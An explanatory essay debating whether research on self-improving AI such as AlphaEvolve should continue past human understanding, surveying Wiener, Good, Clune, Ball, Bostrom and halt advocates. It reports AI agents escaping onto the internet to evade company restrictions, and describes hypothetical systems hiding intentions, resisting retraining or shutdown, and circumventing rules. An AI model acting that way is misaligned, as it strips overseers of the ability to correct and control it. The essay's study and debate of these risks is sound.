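# Should research on self-evolving programs continue once they outstrip human understanding?

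## What self-evolving programs are, and what it means to outstrip human understanding

A self-evolving program is one that improves by a process resembling natural selection. A system makes many variants of the program, scores each one with an automatic test, and builds the next variants from those that scored best. No person writes the individual changes. Computer scientists have worked with evolutionary methods for decades, but since 2023 they have used large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text and code) to propose the variants. The products now include mathematical constructions, chip circuits and parts of the software that trains new AI models.

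People who think about AI disagree over whether research on self-evolving programs should continue once the programs outstrip human understanding, and over who would then decide the direction of technology. Much of that disagreement depends on what "outstrip" means, which a real example makes easier to see.

### How the loop works

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a system called AlphaEvolve in May 2025. According to the system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a person defines what to look for and the system works out how to get it.

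The person supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program can be as crude as functions that return a constant. Special comments mark the blocks of code that may change. The evaluator is a function, h, that takes a candidate solution and returns one or more numbers, where higher means better. Suppose a mathematician wants the largest possible graph (a network of points and lines) that has some property. Then h runs the candidate program to produce a graph, checks that it has the property, and returns its size.

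After that the loop runs without the person:

1. The software picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It assembles these, with their scores, into a prompt.
3. An LLM replies with an edit: take out this stretch of code, put in that one.
4. The software applies the edit, which gives a child program.
5. The evaluator scores the child, which goes into the database and may become a parent in turn.

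In AlphaEvolve's published set-up, two models proposed candidate programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied quantity, and the slower, more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied the occasional better idea. The system can run easy tests before hard ones, so that it rejects bad candidates without using much computing time. FunSearch, DeepMind's predecessor from 2023, needed millions of samples from its LLM and evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and evolves files of up to several hundred lines. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on the system's use in mathematics, describes it in biological terms, with the LLM supplying the mutations and the evaluator serving as the fitness function.

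An LLM's mistakes do little harm in this arrangement because h gives a wrong suggestion a bad score and it drops out. But h is also the main limit, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge, since a task that needs manual experiments falls outside the method. The design already lets a model do small parts of the person's half of the work. When a quality such as simplicity is hard to write into h, a separate LLM can grade it. In another optional mode, the LLM suggests instructions for its own prompts, and these evolve alongside the programs.

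### What AlphaEvolve found

The team tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system matched the best known answer in roughly 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. One improvement concerned the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. The result that drew the most attention was in matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the schoolbook method and 49 by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. For grids of complex numbers, AlphaEvolve found a procedure that takes 48.

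Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, observed in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the new procedure seems to require complex multiplications even when the matrices hold only ordinary numbers. Each of those takes three ordinary multiplications, so the true count for such matrices is between 50 and 144. Davis also asked which problems had yielded nothing new and how much human time the successes had taken, neither of which DeepMind had published. He saw no evidence that the system would be useful for science outside mathematics. Later results weaken that last doubt. Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), lists a 30% cut in one kind of DNA-sequencing error and quantum circuits with a tenth of the earlier error. These are the company's own figures, but outsiders are now in a better position to test them because Google opened the system to all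 its cloud customers in July (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

AlphaEvolve's uses inside Google are more relevant to self-improvement than its mathematical results. A scheduling rule it found for Google's data centres recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made a kernel (a small piece of code that runs over and over) used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini is the family of models that proposes AlphaEvolve's variants, so AlphaEvolve, as Novikov and colleagues note, sped up the training of the LLM that underpins it.

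The system did contribute to its own improvement, then, but only in a limited way. The two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so no improvement to it could have saved more than that. People still supplied the evaluator and put the winning code into service, but optimizing a kernel now took them days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

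### Where the question comes from

The worry is much older than the technology. Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, set it out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* that May. He granted that people may in principle comprehend any machine they build "sooner or later", but argued that a machine can finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it was doing it. Human criticism then comes too late to help, much as a driver may react only after the car has hit the wall. As evidence, he cited the checkers-playing programs of the time, which learned from play. After 10 to 20 hours, they could beat the people who had programmed them, using tactics those people had not foreseen.

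Wiener also argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want, "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which in AlphaEvolve's terms means that the evaluation function h counts bottles. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

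Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel still held that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in later comments on Wiener's work, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still wrote of Wiener's "obsession" with the dangers of automation.

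Samuel's reply works against the idea that a machine has a will of its own, but Wiener's argument didn't depend on that idea. The bottle factory causes trouble because it does exactly what its owner told it to do. Samuel's claim about rules is also weaker now, because the LLM that proposes AlphaEvolve's edits learned its behavior from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. He still has a point about the evaluator, which a person does supply.

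Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, supplied the idea of a loop that feeds itself. The argument, which people usually date to 1965, appears in Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
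3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

By definition, a machine that outdoes every human designer can produce better designs than people can. That doesn't mean it can design something better than itself, or that each round of improvement will be as large as the one before. Without both, there is progress but no explosion. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" come, but Salvaggio (2026) questions this in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Salvaggio argues that today's AI agents run as many copies of one trained model, so their ideas converge, and that a closed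 loop with no fresh input behaves like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker. The argument applies to current systems, and Salvaggio allows that somebody might engineer the missing variety.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. But he also recognized that the machine's docility was crucial. He had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

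### Three ways to outstrip human understanding

People who fear that programs will outstrip human understanding may mean that nobody can say why a result works (beyond explanation), that nobody can tell whether it works (beyond checking), or that nobody steers what the program pursues next (beyond direction). A program can pass one of these points well before another.

Of AlphaEvolve's results, a circuit design comes closest to being beyond explanation. In Google DeepMind's 2026 update, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes a design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next generation of Google's AI chips. But a counterintuitive design may still be explainable, and Dean was helping to promote the product. Engineers also do not need to find a circuit intuitive to use it safely, because they can verify what it computes. When AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit change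 in 2025, the altered circuit had to pass verification that it still computed the same thing.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours, then spent 17 more writing the result in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. If the formal statement matches the original problem, then once Lean has checked the proof, a mathematician can accept it long before following the argument.

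A program that is beyond checking poses a different problem, because the score itself is in doubt and no independent test exists. Wiener's example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It has to learn from war games, since enough experience of real nuclear wars would leave nobody alive. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country, and nobody could tell beforehand by looking at the points.

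Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, who work on finance at MIT, have given the problem a mathematical form. In their model an individual takes action *a* with probability *f*, and *a* pays off with probability *p*. A population grows fastest when *f* equals *p*. Any other *f* costs it, in expected logarithmic growth per generation,

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Suppose an agent generates several variants of itself in each generation and keeps the one its evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator's target is *p*, more variants always reduce the loss faster, although the benefit levels off on hard problems. If the target is wrong, more variants bring the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps rising. For example, if the true *p* is 0.5 and the evaluator's target is 0.9, the formula gives a lasting loss of about 0.51, so the population typically grows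 in each generation by a factor about 40% smaller than it could. Lo and Zhao add that natural selection, which acts on real outcomes, can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. The model shows that a more powerful search does not fix a faulty evaluator, but with only two actions and one number, it is too simple to show how often evaluators are faulty.

A program is beyond direction when people no longer steer it, which is a separate matter from whether they can explain its results or judge their quality. AlphaEvolve is a long way from this. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how people work with the system, describes experts who spent many months working out what to ask for, as each round of results revealed hidden constraints. Steering was most of their job. In Lo and Zhao's model of what they call agent-directed evolution, the agent takes over part of the steering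 by deciding how many variants to try, given the difficulty of the problem and the cost of searching. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose agents rewrite their own code, takes over a different part. A system that took over all of it is still hypothetical. An example would be a version of AlphaEvolve that picked the next piece of Gemini to improve, wrote the test, and installed the winner without asking anybody. Every change might be an improvement, but people would no longer decide what the improvements were for.

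Whether the research should continue may depend on the case. Stopping once people can no longer explain a program would mean rejecting a verified circuit, which is hard to defend when the verification covers what the chip's users need. Someone who accepts the circuit can consistently want the research to stop at the war machine, where no test makes up for the missing understanding. Someone with no objection in either case may still refuse to give up the choice of goals, because even a perfectly accurate evaluator does not determine who should choose what it measures.

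### Weak and strong recursion

Good's self-feeding loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps make a better system, which is then better at making the next. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, argued in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in November 2026 that the phrase covers two very different things. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried materials for more track. Ball considers this the historical norm. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself, which as far as he knows has never happened. Even humans don't qualify, since each generation adds to knowledge but does not design better brains for its children.

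AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini is weak recursion by this test. Ball thinks the same is true of the much larger acceleration of AI research that the evaluation group METR reported at the AI company Anthropic in November 2026. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers very often specify those tasks, working towards objectives that human managers set. He finds ample evidence of weak recursion, on a large and quickly growing scale, and almost none of strong recursion.

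Ball's employer has an interest in that conclusion. But Eryk Salvaggio, who is far less impressed by the industry, doubts even more firmly that its systems can run their own improvement. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 that gave AI agents the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. Lo and Zhao also treat AI that directs its own evolution as a future possibility. People with quite different sympathies thus describe AI research in late 2026 as weakly recursive but not yet strongly so. Some expect this to change soon. Salvaggio quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said in November that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were "a couple of months away".

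Strong recursion would, almost by definition, produce programs that people can't direct. Weak recursion leaves people in charge of the goals, but it can still produce designs that nobody can explain and scores that nobody can verify. The assurance that today's recursion is only weak therefore addresses only part of the concern.

Some people want to continue the research, some want to stop it before programs outstrip human understanding, and others want to continue it within limits tied to what people can still understand. They disagree about whether people can oversee what they do not understand, whether evolved programs keep the aims their makers gave them, how fast programs evolve and how much warning people would have, whether a halt to research would last, and whether people must remain the ones who decide.

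## The case for continuing the research

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that aims to build self-improving AI. People often ask him why he does this work given the dangers. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes that he has lost sleep over the question and takes the risks of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work) very seriously. He tells people who worry about self-improving AI that "I am one of you", then gives three reasons for going ahead anyway.

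Clune's first argument is that the benefits outweigh the risks. Children die of leukaemia, parents develop Alzheimer's disease, and many people lack healthy food and clean water. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and create abundance without further damage to the planet's ecosystems. He expects massive disruption along the way and says society will have to rethink how it shares out resources. He does not quantify the benefits or the risks.

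Clune also believes that humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is help make it safe. He wants the most capable people working on it, especially those who care about safety. Judging whether a halt is impossible requires evidence about treaties, chips and past moratoriums. But even if self-improving AI is inevitable, its date isn't fixed, and a well-funded company may bring it forward. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reported in May 2026 that investors had valued Clune's company at $4.65 billion. According to Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, about two-thirds of the $650 million then went on computing power from Amazon.

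Others are doing the same. Investors put more than $3 billion into self-improvement start-ups within six months, by an incomplete count in the Chinese business report *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (Huxiu, 2026). Jeff Dean, who promoted AlphaEvolve's chip circuit as DeepMind's chief scientist, has left to co-found one of these start-ups, with a first funding round of $1 billion. According to Huxiu, no company has yet got the full loop to work, and Recursive has shown no verifiable results. Still, if enough able researchers reason as Clune does, their work helps make his prediction come true.

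Clune stands to gain if the research continues. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and he was already publishing on both the promise and the dangers of such methods in 2019 and 2020. But his stake is a reason to want outside evidence wherever he asks for trust, such as in his pledge that Recursive will prioritize safety and expand its safety work as the technology grows more powerful.

### Using open-ended search to find failures

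Clune's remaining reason is that the same methods can make AI safer, and here he can point to experiments. One of them deals with a practical problem: people who test a new AI model can only look for the abilities and failures that occur to them. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used one model, the "scientist", to invent tests for another, the "subject". The same model can play both parts. The method works like this:

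1. The software keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!".
2. It shows the scientist a random sample from the archive. The scientist writes a new family of tasks as computer code, with instructions and a scoring rule, and adjusts the difficulty to how well the subject copes.
3. The scientist compares the new family with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
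4. The subject attempts the tasks that remain, several times over. The software records what it consistently solves as a capability and what it consistently fails as a failure mode.

AlphaEvolve runs a similar loop but keeps the programs that score best against a fixed target. The software here has no target and keeps whatever is new. Researchers call this open-ended search, and it is suited to looking for problems nobody has thought of.

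Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the scientist that proposed tasks and the model that attempted them, and collected 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a new 17-clue variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize them and change "dog" to "cat", it did not replace "dog". About a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new at the end of the run. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 as scientist, the search produced 2,873 tasks, many of them more abstract, which suggests that each model misses tasks that another would find.

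The researchers then asked people to check the results. These reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and their verdicts mostly agreed with the automatic scores (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But the automatic scores were slightly too high, and agreement dropped on tasks that the reviewers rated very difficult. Even one of the successes that Lu and colleagues chose to display is doubtful. The task was to describe a solid from its outlines, and they present GPT-4o's answer as surprisingly good. Yet read literally, the answer's front view shows a solid 7 units tall, while its side view shows one 5 units tall.

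This supports Clune's claim, within limits. The method finds failures cheaply, including some that people would probably have missed. But its scoring is least reliable on the hardest tasks, which matter most if programs are to outstrip human understanding. The experiments also used 2024 models that gave single written answers, whereas the incidents that worry people today involve agents working for hours or days. Lu and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to other safety tests. They also suggest that models could train on the tasks it invents, in which case it would help make models more capable as well as find their weaknesses. Clune himself has written about the tension between control and creativity in open-ended systems, which are useful because they surprise their makers.

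### Recursion as the normal pattern of technology

Dean Ball's November essay in Hyperdimensional makes a narrower case than Clune's. Ball opposes a ban on weak recursion, the use of AI as an input to better AI. But he thinks that allowing AI to control the development of its successors, with little or no practical human oversight, is "a bad idea", and he supports laws against it worldwide. He says humans should stay in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact".

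Ball argues in part that weak recursion is the historical norm, so a ban would forbid something ordinary. He compares the fear of recursion to the climate movement, which in his view began with carbon emissions and drifted into hostility to energy use in general. He also argues that each danger comes with a benefit. The chemistry skill that could help somebody make a weapon could also yield new materials, and an AI system that finds holes in software exposes existing flaws, some of which hostile governments may already know about. Finally, every leading AI company relies on AI for its safety work, including monitoring other AI agents. Ball thinks making AI safe would be far harder without that help, and perhaps impossible.

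The historical argument is a good answer to anyone alarmed by the word "recursion", because it shows that recursion is familiar. But it doesn't show that this case is safe, and Ball doesn't claim it does. He expects that weak recursion could make the best AI systems more capable, and riskier, within about a year, a faster change than any seen so far. His point about software holes is also weaker than it looks, because a hole known only to a few governments does less damage than one that anybody with a capable model can find. The safety argument seems to me the strongest of the three.

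A ban on using AI in AI research would remove the systems that monitor other AI agents, and nobody has proposed a way for people to monitor those agents as quickly without AI.

Ball's line between help and control only works if outsiders can tell which side of it a company is on, and at present they mostly can't. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on the company's own acceleration and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, shortly before a stock-market flotation at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Ball, who works for a competitor, also mentions the redactions, and he wants the largest companies to let in outside evaluators, disclose incidents and undergo audits.

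Ball's line would also apply to Clune's company, Recursive. *Recursive Superintelligence*, by GV, one of the company's lead investors, describes a system that will find its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. A person supplies AlphaEvolve's evaluator, but Recursive's system would supply part of its own. Tim Rocktäschel, another co-founder, wants to break through what the novelist Stanisław Lem called the information barrier, the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb. The Decoder reports that the company hopes to do this by fully automating the scientific method, starting with AI research. Going beyond what people can follow is therefore part of Recursive's purpose. Clune promises to steward the technology carefully, but he doesn't say which decisions people would keep, so it is unclear whether Ball would allow what Recursive is trying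 to build.

### Opening self-improvement to everyone

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, worries more about who holds the technology. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog in June, Howard offers an "easy solution" to those who want to slow self-improvement. The laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for research on frontier AI (the most capable models of the time), while everyone else gets access to it. He accuses Anthropic of doing the reverse by using its top model for frontier research and threatening to sabotage others who try the same. He says this advances the frontier and worsens the imbalance of power. Howard himself would prefer to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible" rather than slow down.

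Howard's rule would not stop the frontier from advancing, although he claims it would "by definition". The second-best laboratory could use the best model to build a better one and take the lead, and the third could then overtake it in the same way. The rule would, however, keep any one company from getting far ahead, which is Howard's main concern.

The concern about power is still a serious objection to restricting the research, because a restriction that exempts a few trusted companies or governments leaves them with a tool that nobody else has. But openness is also risky, because each additional group that can run the loop might run it carelessly, and nobody can recall a model after publishing it. Howard's proposal would spread the choice of goals among more people, but it would not help them check a program whose results they cannot judge.

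### The cost of delay

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who introduced many people to the idea of superintelligence and its dangers, has tried to supply the numbers that Clune leaves out. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares AI development to a risky operation for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease will. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people already die every day.

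His simplest calculation goes as follows. Suppose that a person can expect L more years of life without superintelligence, and M more years in total with it if all goes well. Suppose also that launching it carries a probability x that everybody dies at once. Someone who accepts the gamble gets M years with probability 1 − x and none with probability x, so the expected number is (1 − x)M. That is more than L if

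x < 1 − L/M.

Bostrom sets L, the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, at 40 (roughly the world's life expectancy minus its median age). For M, the average with superintelligence, he imagines that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. M would then be about 1,400, and building superintelligence would raise life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone were below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, M would be 60 and the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

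Most people would find both figures unacceptable, partly because the formula leaves out their dislike of risk. Under the formula, a coin flip between doubling one's remaining life and dying immediately is an even trade, but Bostrom grants that few people would take it. He therefore tries a version in which each extra year counts for a little less than the one before. With the standard formula for this and a degree of risk aversion he takes from health economics, the two thresholds fall to about 93% and 26%.

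A choice between now and never is also unrealistic, since safety research may reduce the danger while people wait. In Bostrom's next model, a person's yearly chance of dying is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400), and safety work shrinks the risk of catastrophe at a continuous rate r. Waiting a year gives the average person a 2.5% chance of missing the benefits, but it also makes the launch safer. The two balance when the risk has fallen to

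(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Anyone who starts above that level should wait until the risk comes down to it, and anyone who starts below it should launch at once. Here is what the formula gives for three rates of progress:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
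| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if safety work moves at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. In the top row, this reasoning leads to launching immediately despite a 50% chance of killing everybody, because a year's delay would hardly improve the odds.

Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future usually favors a later launch of superintelligence, while expecting life to be much better afterwards favors an earlier one. He also argues that safety researchers will learn fastest once they have the real system to study. He therefore recommends an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before full deployment.

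Bostrom's advice to pause between finishing a system and deploying it fits self-evolving programs imperfectly. The pause is valuable because researchers can examine the finished system and use its abilities to speed up their work. If they can neither explain the system nor check its results, they will learn less from studying it. A self-improving program may also have no clear launch date, because a company that uses it to design its successor has already put it to work. Bostrom acknowledges that deployment may be gradual, but he expects his main points to carry over.

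*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states that its analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit predicted that people would cite it as if it did. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) partly bore out this prediction in *Import AI 445*, where he headlined his summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

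### Whose lives count, and who agreed to the gamble

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are alive now. If everyone dies, it includes the loss of their remaining years but not the absence of later generations. He acknowledges this in a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he explains that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimizing the risk of extinction, but set it aside for future work "which might never get done".

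The omission greatly changes the result of his own formula. In this version, m₀ is the yearly chance that humanity dies out from other causes, instead of the chance that one person dies. If m₀ is 0.1% and falls to almost nothing after a successful launch, and safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk is just under 1%, instead of 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about 29 years. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but any figure far below 2.5% has a similar effect. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept larger ones.

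Bostrom replied to critics on LessWrong that he wouldn't endorse the narrow view all things considered, but he thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics and worth studying separately. He added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, which seems right. Someone can spend most of their money on their own family and still refuse to accept a one-in-five chance of human extinction. Bostrom's numbers apply to someone who gives the future no weight, and few people hold that view.

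The gamble also affects people who refuse to take it. Kulveit used the surgery comparison to argue against Bostrom, because a patient decides whether to have an operation, but here a planner would decide for everyone. Häggström's main demand in *Full speed ahead!* is consent. He thinks that asking every person on Earth would amount to a ban, which is too much even for him, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He finds Bostrom's silence on consent elitist.

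Supporters of an early launch can reply that delay is also imposed on people who would choose otherwise. Bostrom shows that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from launching early. If success would add 20 years to everyone's life, a young person with 60 years left should accept a risk of death of up to 25%, while someone with five years left should accept up to 80%. A long delay would take away the second person's only chance of those extra years without their consent. This is a fair argument against treating delay as neutral, but a failed launch is the worse imposition. Delay leaves sick people with an illness they already had, whereas a failed launch kills people who were in no danger, and a society that has delayed can still decide to launch.

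The result also depends on M. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections as well as ageing. But the figure is a guess about medicine that does not exist, and the break-even risk falls quickly as M shrinks. With L at 40, a gain of five years justifies a risk of about 11%, and a gain of two years less than 5%. The formula also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Another commenter on LessWrong thought that a few powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everybody else in permanent servitude. If 1,400 years of servitude were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the break-even chance of a bad outcome would drop from 97% to about 49%. A third participant doubted this scenario because the economic reason for servitude disappears once machines do everything better, though people might still be kept in servitude out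 of cruelty.

Superintelligence may not be the only route to a longer life. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 400 years, someone facing a 20% risk from superintelligence that fell by a tenth each year would do best to wait about 24 years instead of eight months. He considers progress in longevity medicine slow so far, but thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. To that extent, the daily death toll supports using AI in medicine, which doesn't require letting programs design their own successors.

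## The case for stopping before the point is reached

A society that delays self-improving AI can change its mind next year, but it may not get another decision once it has built a system it can't correct. The case for a halt rests on this difference and doesn't require believing that disaster is likely.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, explains what it would mean for a system to be beyond correction. When an AI model misbehaves today, its makers can return to an earlier version, retrain the model or pause their work. A system far more capable than people might hide its intentions, resist retraining and prevent anyone from replacing it. Lermen calls this an unrecoverable alignment failure (alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the aims its makers intended). The argument for a halt then goes as follows:

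1. A program that improves itself or designs its successors could become capable enough to stop people from correcting it.
2. If its aims were harmful by then, people could neither recall it nor use the lessons of the failure to build a better one.
3. Nobody can currently verify a system's aims well enough to rule this out beforehand.
4. Nobody knows at which round of improvement people would lose the ability to correct it.
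5. When a mistake would be permanent and would affect everyone, those who want to take the risk must show that it is acceptable. Other people don't have to show that it isn't.
6. Nobody has shown that it is acceptable.
7. The research should therefore stop while people can still correct what it produces, and resume only when somebody has shown that the risk is acceptable.

Supporters of a halt want to stop the research while people still understand the programs. People can switch off a program they don't understand, but they will find it hard to tell when the switch is about to stop working.

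The case for stopping early depends heavily on the claim that nobody can verify a system's aims, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, and that training rewards behaviour, though many different aims could produce the same behaviour. Researchers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to escape, yet the methods must work the first time on a system that could escape. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

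One objection to stopping early is that AI systems improve in steps, so the first serious failure will probably be one that people survive and learn from. One such failure has already happened. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a July incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions. It says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The incident is good evidence that people may notice a failure late, but not that they can't correct one, because OpenAI was still able to contain the agents. Whether the next failure will be as easy to contain depends on how much more capable the next agents are.

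### From relinquishment to deferral

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a famous version of the argument in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an April 2000 essay for *Wired*. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) and robotics because their products might copy themselves and, unlike a bomb that goes off once, repeat a mistake indefinitely. He also thought knowledge alone might be enough to create these dangers, whereas nuclear weapons took rare materials and large facilities to make. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. As a precedent, he cited the United States, which had renounced biological weapons before any treaty required it to.

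Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whose predictions had prompted Joy's essay, replied in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He thought giving up whole fields was unworkable because dangerous technologies grow out of thousands of small, useful steps, so there is no single project to cancel. A ban broad enough to cover every step would need a totalitarian state to enforce it, and would drive the work underground, to the least responsible people. Kurzweil did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a guideline that nanotechnologists should not build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

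That guideline forbids one dangerous property and leaves the rest of the field alone. Ball's proposal to allow weak recursion and outlaw strong recursion does the same. But Kurzweil didn't believe such a rule would protect people from AI more intelligent than they are. He conceded that no purely technical safeguard would work, because the AI could get around whatever people devised, and he put his hope in open markets and in AI that embodies human values. His reply to Joy is therefore useful to anyone drafting a ban, but it gives little reason to think that going ahead is safe.

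Michael Bess, a historian at Vanderbilt University, used much the same concession to argue for waiting. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, an online appendix to a 2015 book, he imagines a robot with human-like motives that asks how it could improve itself. It redesigns its body and software, then uses its new abilities to do so again. The third round takes half as long as the first, and within weeks the robot is unrecognizable.

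Bess argues that an off-switch or fixed moral rules could prevent this only by making the robot much less useful. A truly autonomous robot will eventually find a way round the rules, and one that can't is not autonomous. Since people can't have both full control and full usefulness, he would defer such machines indefinitely, until "we are completely certain that they would not prove harmful".

I think the dilemma is too simple, because a system can be free to choose its methods but not its aims. AlphaEvolve finds solutions that nobody foresaw, but it can't change the evaluator that scores them. Bess could reply that a much more intelligent system would find a way to change its evaluator too, but that is a prediction that doesn't follow from the meaning of "autonomous". His standard of proof is also impossible to meet, because nobody is ever completely certain that a powerful technology will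 be harmless. Indefinite deferral would therefore be a permanent ban in practice.

### Why automated research may carry new risks

Human researchers have always been able to make dangerous discoveries, so a case for stopping automated research in particular has to show that automation adds to the danger. Lermen, a researcher at the AI-safety programme MATS, gives three reasons to think it does.

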